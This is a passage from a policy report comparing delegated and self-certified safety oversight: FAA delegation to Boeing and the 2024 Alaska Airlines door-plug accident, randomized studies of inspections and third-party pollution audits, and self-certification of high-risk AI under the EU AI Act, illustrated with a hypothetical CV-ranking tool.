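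Concern about delegation predates ODA. Roberts writes in *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new* that critics objected to Boeing's large part in certifying the 777 in the mid-1990s. The 777 did not suffer crashes like those of the MAX, so delegation alone is unlikely to explain the disaster. Later changes seem more important, namely the looser ties between representatives and the FAA and an office with too few experienced engineers to follow a late redesign.

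### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but limited it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature of an airliner, it must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's assumption that MAX pilots would react in time.

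The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve new members of a company's ODA unit, which restores some of the control it had over individual designees. Companies may not stop these employees from talking to the agency, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

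These measures address the failures on the MAX quite closely, but they still need a capable regulator. A law can force Boeing to send the FAA a simulator result, but an engineer there must have the time and knowledge to see why it matters. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general was still not convinced that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, or that Boeing's unit was independent enough. (The next section takes up what happened in Boeing's factories.)

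The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations but set target dates almost five years away for many of them because it wanted to agree on changes with foreign authorities. The public record of the audit lists two as still open. One would strengthen the procedures of the FAA group that evaluates pilots' training and operating needs, and the other would update the rule for changed products.

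## Boeing's factories and the door plug accident of 2024

A factory can build a sound design badly. On 5 January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at nearly 15,000 feet, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The crew landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

Congress had tightened the rules on delegation three years earlier. Since November 2019, the FAA had also issued all airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. An FAA employee must therefore have certified this aircraft, which Boeing delivered in October 2023 with four bolts missing.

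### How the bolts went missing

The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Four bolts stop it from sliding upward off its fittings. Without them, the plug moved upward over 154 flights before it came free, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said at a hearing covered by Good Morning America that even one properly installed bolt could have held the plug in place.

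The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to a repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023 Boeing staff inspected the newly arrived fuselage and found five faulty rivets beside the plug. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace them. Five days later a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found they were "just painted over". The contractor later said he had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejected them again.

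To replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which cancels the part's earlier approval, lists the steps for putting it back and requires a quality inspector to check the result. On 17 September someone wrote in the factory's message tracker that any removal needed a record first. By the next morning the plug had been opened without one. The employee who usually did this rare job was on leave.

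Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day a quality inspector gave the repair final approval. She told the NTSB that this meant checking that the recorded steps were signed, not looking at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug. The NTSB never learned who had opened or closed it.

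Boeing caught the false rivet record because an inspector looked at the rivets, but its check of the plug depended on a removal record that did not exist. An auditor could still have found the omission by comparing Boeing's message tracker, which had an entry about a mechanic opening the door, with its production system, which had no removal record. This would have been like comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output of implants.

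NTSB member Michael Graham wrote that he doubted Boeing's systems at the time would have caught such an error even if staff had documented the removal.

### What earlier audits had found

Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. NTSB figures show that Boeing and the FAA had known for years that employees had trouble following it.

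| Evidence about the removal instruction | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial revisions by Boeing | 11 | 2013–2023 |
| Alerts from Boeing to its staff | 12 | 2020–2023 |
| Employee reports to Boeing | 35 | January 2019 to April 2024 |
| Violations Boeing disclosed to the FAA | 9 | 2018–2023 |
| Violations the FAA raised with Boeing | 7 | 2018–2023 |
| FAA audit findings at Renton that cited the instruction | 0 of 68 | October 2022 to September 2023 |

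Some of the employee reports may date from after the accident. But Boeing's internal audits had also repeatedly found unauthorized removals, and one of its disclosures to the FAA concerned a wing panel that came off in flight. Boeing had therefore found the weakness through its first-line self-assessment. It responded mainly with reminders, training and additions to the instruction that made it harder to use. The FAA accepted all of these corrections. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, but it had not finished when the plug blew out.

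Boeing's records also contain 62 documented cases of staff opening or removing door plugs since 2018, all with the required paperwork. These cases are weak evidence of compliance, because a search of the records cannot find a removal that nobody recorded. The inspections that the FAA ordered after the accident, which covered 171 aircraft, are better evidence. Every plug that mechanics inspected had its bolts, so this particular error was probably rare.

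The factory's staff had also become less experienced. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent. Four of five door team members the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors and had never opened a plug. Boeing had not assessed the risks of this change before it raised production.

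### Why the FAA's audits missed it

In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and alleged 68 violations, including 33 about control of the manufacturing process and 10 about documents. None of these findings involved Boeing's instruction for removing parts, although other FAA records showed years of trouble with it. The NTSB could not establish whether or how the FAA's planning software used past violations to choose what to audit next. The FAA normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case.

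The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) describes an audit that began 18 months before the accident. The auditors found that the FAA had done more than 300 audits of Boeing factories and suppliers in three years, although its own rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose which to examine. They tended to pick familiar areas and rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, while the door plug was closed on a Tuesday evening, during the second shift.

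Inspectors also treated most faults as one-off mistakes. Of the 107 inspection and testing violations they recorded at the 737 factory over the three years, they classified only three as systemic. The FAA might not ask Boeing to look for the underlying cause of a violation classified as isolated, yet one such violation involved deficient work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

Boeing reported about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 violations in the FAA's case files for those years. This figure covers only known faults, so it doesn't measure how many Boeing and the FAA both missed. The share of device recalls that makers initiate has the same limitation.

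The auditors also looked at first article inspections, in which a manufacturer examines an early example of a part to show that its production process can meet the design. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete first article inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspection prevented errors. But Boeing had been delivering the aircraft since 2011, and the FAA manager overseeing its production did not know that the inspections were missing or incomplete.

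After the accident, the FAA ran a special audit of the 737 line and found violations in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The NTSB does not give the number of violations. Manufacturing process control had been the largest category in the FAA's ordinary audits, so the agency had evidence of Boeing's trouble there before the accident.

### Pressure on employees who act for the FAA

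Between May and July 2021, the FAA examined whether Boeing employees with delegated powers could work independently. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), 35 percent of respondents to the FAA's survey voiced concerns about undue influence. The report's account of the survey does not give a response rate. The FAA interviewed 32 people, about 2 percent of the 1,400 in Boeing's unit. If those were the survey's respondents, about 11 people voiced concerns, which would be enough to justify a proper investigation but too few to estimate how common the problem was. The FAA said it planned to survey all 1,400 anonymously.

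In May 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five, to check for improvements in independence and self-auditing, among other things. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted that decision in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) and asked the FAA whether Boeing had met the conditions.

An expert panel that Congress ordered in the 2020 act reported in February 2024. It made 27 findings based on documents, interviews and surveys from six company locations, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still use pay and furlough rankings to retaliate against employees, according to an extract in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*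 (2024).

The panel made 53 recommendations: 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA says in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agrees with all of them and is tracking their completion.

Complaints took a long time to resolve. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The agency had taken an average of 335 days to close 14 of them and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing contributed to the delay. Until mid-2023, it took almost six months on average to report an allegation. It then began reporting within a week but still left out details the FAA needed.

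The NTSB planned its own survey of Boeing employees for October 2024 but dropped it after a strike stopped production for seven weeks. In interviews with the NTSB, several production workers mentioned schedule pressure, but most did not think it was excessive, and none said that managers had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. Some feared reprisals for raising problems. The NTSB concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture from such a small group.

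### Which powers the FAA took back and returned

After the two crashes, the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for each MAX. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production faults. Boeing kept its wider authorization, so delegation continued, but the FAA did the final check of each MAX and 787 itself.

In August 2023, FAA officials proposed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request cited steady improvement in Boeing's aircraft, but according to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the official's own data showed the opposite trend for the 737. The average number of problems that FAA inspectors found on each 737 had risen by an estimated 0.091 a month, or nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had inspected only three 787s, too few to show a trend. The managers who supported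 the request also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure.

The auditors asked the FAA for its criteria for returning these powers. The agency said it had some but could not produce them, and it agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by September 2025. Senior officials had not approved the request to return the powers when the door plug blew out, and the FAA then stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production.

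From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them, because Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's were reporting similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The change took effect on 20 July (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). The FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

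Having Boeing and the FAA take turns inspecting aircraft was a better test than an official's impression of steady improvement. If Boeing's inspectors had been lenient, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA on similar aircraft. But they presumably knew about the comparison and may become less strict now that it is over. Funk gives no figures for the findings and no threshold that Boeing had to meet. Two groups that inspect finished aircraft in the same way can also agree because both overlook the same things, such as bolts behind a wall panel.

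### Did more direct checking improve quality?

The rising number of problems per aircraft does not prove that Boeing's work got worse while the FAA issued the certificates, because inspectors may have become more thorough, just as a rise in recalls can reflect better detection. But the figures don't show an improvement either. Direct inspection found faults before delivery, and it stopped Boeing from presenting an aircraft without notice and expecting one of its own employees to approve it in a hurry. It did not prevent the Alaska Airlines accident, because the final check came too late for inspectors to see the plug's bolts.

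After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's and Spirit's factories and began hiring over 15 more. Boeing and the FAA also refined six quality measures, including hours of rework per aircraft and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory. Boeing says these measures have helped it target risk assessments and keep production healthy. The NTSB report describes the measures but does not give their values before and after the changes, so it does not show whether the extra inspectors made a difference.

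The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. But it does not plan to finish improving the system that should identify repeat violations until September 2027, more than a year after it returned the certificates. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the return by saying that inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. The accident supports that argument, provided the inspectors do move to earlier stages, because anyone who had looked at the plug on the evening of 19 September could have seen the empty bolt holes.

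Boeing's finance chief acknowledged after the accident that the company had for years prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over building them properly. The company has since revised the removal instruction and now allows only specially trained staff to create removal records. New door workers must perform each listed task ten times under supervision. If key work on an aircraft is unfinished, staff must now assess the risk and plan how to manage it before the aircraft moves to the next factory position.

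Better instructions and training make staff more likely to record a removal, but they do not reveal one that nobody records. A new design for the plug could reveal such a removal. It adds two devices that hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing, and the wall panels will not fit unless those devices are engaged. It also attaches the bolts to cords, so they hang in view when someone takes them out. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start installing the new design on new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

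## Controlled studies of self-policing and inspection

The PIP, Philips and Boeing cases are well known because the checks failed. Such cases show how oversight fails, but not how often it works. Suppose 1,000 dangerous faults arise under each of two systems, and one system stops 990 of them while the other stops 500. Someone who reads only accident reports will see only failures under both, because faults that inspectors catch don't lead to accident reports.

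Warnings are hard to judge for the same reason. Boeing employees sent the company 35 reports about its instruction for removing parts, which looks damning after the door plug accident. The reports would look less damning if workers at factories without accidents complained just as often, but accident investigators seldom have that comparison.

Levine's 2012 testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, described two further problems with measuring the effect of inspections. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, although the inspections did not cause them. Injury rates also usually fall after a sudden rise, so an inspector who arrives after a bad year may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. According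 to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even studies that match or statistically adjust their comparison groups can be highly inaccurate.

### Laws that make companies plan

Fourteen US states adopted laws like the one in Massachusetts that make users of toxic chemicals review their production and plan to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 manufacturers. Plants under a planning law cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 percent relative to the others, but the effect faded after about six years.

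A likely reason is that companies find the cheap savings in their first plan and fewer in later ones. That would fit Coglianese and Lazer's account of such laws, since companies would carry out only the changes that were profitable.

However, the plants supplied the release figures themselves, and a plant that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical does not have to report it, so some of the apparent reduction may be pollution that went unreported. The 14 states may also have differed from the rest in ways that would have lowered pollution anyway.

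Two other studies support the finding that state policy can matter. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs and found strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases. Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, found that state toxic-waste laws were effective at plants owned by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2001. She used the same kind of self-reported data as Bennear, so her study has the same main weakness.

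In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash considered four empirical studies of requirements and incentives aimed at management. They concluded that such measures can improve a company's environmental record, but not reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Companies that promise to police themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied plants regulated under the Clean Air Act. On average, plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

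The improvement was clear among plants with good compliance records. Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement among plants with poor records, although that does not prove these plants failed to improve. Regulators also gave the plants with good records an "inspection holiday" but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others. The choice of measure mattered because, if the study had counted violations that inspectors found, fewer visits alone would have made the plants with good records look better.

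Toffel and Short explain the result partly through signalling. A code of conduct is easy to adopt, for careless companies as well as careful ones. Disclosing a violation is harder, because the company has to look for it and then admit it to an agency that can punish it. But companies chose whether to take part, so those that volunteered may already have planned to improve.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data on Clean Air Act plants from 1993 to 2003 to study when companies keep such promises. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were again less likely to follow through. These results make the inspection holiday look risky, since it removes some of the surveillance that helps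 companies keep their promises.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had much weaker enforcement. The industry's US trade association introduced it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster and required members to adopt codes on safety and pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic releases of members and non-members over about a decade and found that members improved more slowly. Toffel and Short cite this as a case where self-regulation was linked to worse performance. They also cite a meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programs in which participants improved no more than non-participants.

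Responsible Care may not have caused the slower improvement, because the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out. The result comes from the program's early years, when the association had no explicit sanctions for members that did little. According to Coglianese and Nash, the association later required members to have an externally verified management system.

A similar problem affects the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Participants have injury rates far below their industry average, but they need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine supposes that 100 average firms adopt the program's methods and that the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only these can join. The members will appear to have improved after adopting the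 methods.

### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency had not chosen, matching them by industry, region and approximate number of employees. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

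The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often tell companies to keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, when OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled.

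Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the controls, and their compensation costs were 26 percent lower. The effect seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, but the estimate for sales was imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise.

Although the inspections were random, a US Department of Labor review rated this causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn firms, so they had to build a control group by matching. Some of the controls may have been firms that the agency selected but never visited.

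Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA randomly selected some of the country's most hazardous workplaces for inspection, which provided a larger and cleaner test. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the results for 13,251 of these workplaces. Selection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over four years. About 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected, and the estimated reduction there was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

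*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection under the same program reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 over five years. Both pairs of figures imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace, so the estimates differ in the effect of an inspection, not in how dangerous the workplaces were. They probably differ because OSHA inspected 24 percent of the unselected workplaces within the next three years. The 4 percent figure does not correct for this, so it is too low. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate.

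These trials measure what a government visit adds at firms that already have their own safety duties. They do not show whether the firms' own checks improved or managers only fixed what the inspector pointed out.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changed auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

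Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as PIP had chosen and paid TÜV, although the board could strike off an auditor for false reports and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Officials barely used the reports because they did not believe them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

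For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different audit arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the reformed audits.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
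| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Rechecks of readings | Almost none | A random 20 percent |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for these plants' business.

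To set the bonuses, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the recheck and divided by the standard deviation of the rechecks, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, then combined them:

accuracy score = (average water gap + average air gap) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant the readings matched on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

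Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants with ordinary audits, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the limit, including 73 percent just below it (between 75 and 100 percent of the limit). The rechecks found 41 percent within the limit, including 19 percent just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limits, while the rechecks found 56 percent.

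The reform cut these false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants with reformed audits were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but the measured fall in air pollution was small and compatible with no change. Much of the overall difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

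The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The experiment could not show which part of the package mattered most. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Higher pay alone is a weak explanation, because the researchers estimated that the extra work cost auditors more on average than the extra fee brought in. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and recheckers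 to begin colluding.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL presents this as an expansion of the tested reforms, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had not introduced on-site rechecking four years later. The experiment did not measure the effect of this weaker version. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but stayed with annual self-certification. India's national Environment Audit Rules have been in force since August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains.

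Other industries could not simply copy the design. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions in a day, but may need months to understand a bank's accounts or an aircraft's software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. (Proposals for AI auditors face the same problem and come later.)

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In Gujarat, auditors reported 0.10 standard deviations more pollution at plants with reformed audits, although these plants ended up polluting less. A researcher with only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse. Bennear had to rely on plants' own figures, so her 30 percent estimate is less certain than the Gujarat results, even though her sample was far larger.

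Sanctions explain much of the contrast between Gujarat and Responsible Care. A polluter in Gujarat could lose its electricity, while a member of the early Responsible Care program risked little. Threats can make a plant reduce pollution that officials can measure. But when a threat makes a company promise internal checks that officials cannot see, it may produce only the promise. Short and Toffel studied promises, which would explain why their finding about threats seems to contradict the evidence from Gujarat.

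Inspections without a credible penalty also achieve less. Duflo's team ran a parallel experiment in Gujarat with extra government inspections. A project summary on Grantome calls the improvements costly, because officials had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. In a later trial in Surat, all the factories had continuous emissions monitors, but only half had to trade permits for their emissions. According to J-PAL, those factories cut pollution by 20 to 30 percent relative to the rest, so putting a price on pollution reduced it more than monitoring under the ordinary rules did.

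Another difference between the schemes is that planning laws covered reluctant companies as well as willing ones, while Responsible Care and the Audit Policy covered only those that had chosen to take part. Even among volunteers, the Audit Policy's clearest gains were at plants that already complied well. The companies that most need self-policing therefore seem the least likely to do it properly, which is a reason to keep inspecting them.

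### Harms too rare to count

Workplace injuries and factory emissions are frequent enough for a trial to measure. Air crashes caused by a design fault are not. If researchers split companies into two equal groups and accidents are independent, the number of accidents they need across both groups is roughly:

accidents needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the accident rate under the new scheme divided by the rate under the old one, and the formula gives the number of accidents a trial needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. Researchers would have to wait for about 3,500 accidents to detect a 9 percent reduction, which is what OSHA's inspections seem to achieve. They would need about 65 to detect even a halving of the rate, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two.

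A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose a careful plant has a 10 percent chance of a violation each year and a careless one has a 50 percent chance. Ten clean years are then about 350 times as likely at the careful plant, so a regulator can reasonably inspect a plant with that record less. If the yearly chances of a disaster are instead 0.1 and 1 percent, ten clean years are only about 1.1 times as likely at the safer plant. The riskier plant would then earn an inspection holiday almost as often as the safer one.

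Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented nearly twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. But according to an essay for the Center for Progressive Reform, targeting by injury rate misses firms that under-report and firms whose hazards "have not yet caused grave harm". For example, a chemical plant with few injuries may still be at high risk of an explosion.

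Researchers can still test whether companies and auditors accurately report the warning signs of a disaster, as the rechecks in Gujarat did for pollution. A regulator could repeat a random sample of a company's safety tests and compare the results, without waiting for an accident. This would expose invented or flattering results. It would be much less useful for finding problems that both sets of tests miss. The Gujarat recheckers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so they could not have found a pollutant that neither group measured.

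## Self-certification of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most companies that sell high-risk AI in the European Union will not need to hire an outside auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat had to. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets them assess their own systems, declare that the systems comply and attach the CE mark, which PIP also put on its breast implants. National authorities may then check systems on the market.

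No company has yet had to self-certify a high-risk system under the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them six days before that date. The rules for hiring and other sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

### Who may certify alone

AI can be high-risk under the act in two ways. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs outside assessment. The company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the provider, and an organization that uses it is a deployer.

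Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the act with the recent changes marked. Article 43 sets the conformity assessment for each kind of system. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, and no notified body takes part. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces, providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body must examine their quality management system and technical file. Once the EU has a full set of standards for biometrics, assessment by a notified body will become optional in that area.

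AI in an Annex I product follows the conformity assessment procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body also assesses the AI.

Annex VI describes internal control in three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that file.

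The provider does not have to send the file to anyone, and Annex VI does not require the people who check it to be independent of those who built the system. The Boeing employees who approved designs at least acted on behalf of the FAA.

### A hiring tool from classification to sale

Suppose a software company with 400 employees and annual sales of 60 million euros plans to launch a program in January 2028 that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It first has to decide whether the program is high-risk. Annex III covers AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it does only one of the following:

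- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, without replacing human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their personal data could not. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that uses AI to screen CVs for apprenticeships, and concludes that no exemption applies. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person has the final word (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

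The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months late, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

The company first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. If it describes its ranking program as preparation for a recruiter's assessment, it has to write down its reasons and add a short entry to a public EU database. It can then start selling the program without anyone's approval and skip every later step. Under the FDA's Pre-Cert plan, the agency would at least have confirmed the risk category.

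If the company accepts that the program is high-risk, it needs a quality management system. Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It also requires a statement of which managers are responsible for what.

The company must also test the program before sale, against measures and thresholds it set in advance. Suppose the program shortlists 30 percent of the men in a test and 24 percent of equally qualified women. The act requires the company to look for such bias and reduce it, but does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. The company chooses its own pass mark, whereas under the FDA's change control plans the agency agrees to the pass mark beforehand.

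The results go into the technical file, along with the program's purpose, design, training data and known limits. If the program runs on another company's language model, that company must agree in writing to give the program's developer the information and technical access the developer needs.

After the three checks in Annex VI, the company signs a declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the program's compliance. It attaches the CE mark in digital form, registers the program in the EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. The public can read the declaration and the instructions for use, but the rest of the file stays with the company. The instructions must state the program's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

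The company alone makes each of the following judgments, at least until an authority asks about it.

| What only the provider judges | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the program is high-risk | It calls a ranking "preparation" |
| Whether the quality system meets Article 17 | Staff do not follow the written procedures |
| Which tests to run and what gap to accept | Nobody tests how the program treats disabled applicants |
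| Whether the technical file shows compliance | The test CVs do not resemble real ones |
| Whether an update needs a new assessment | It treats a retrained model as a minor change |
| Whether a complaint is a serious incident | It sees a pattern of unfair rejections as isolated cases |

A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the company planned the change and described it in its original file. No authority has to approve these planned changes in advance.

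### What the standards cover

Some of the act's requirements are broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must be "appropriate". Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. When the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but must then make the whole case themselves.

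Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

The first standard published was EN 18286, on quality management systems. The committee circulated a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), in October 2025 and published the final version in July 2026. The Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. The other standards for high-risk AI were still in development at that point.

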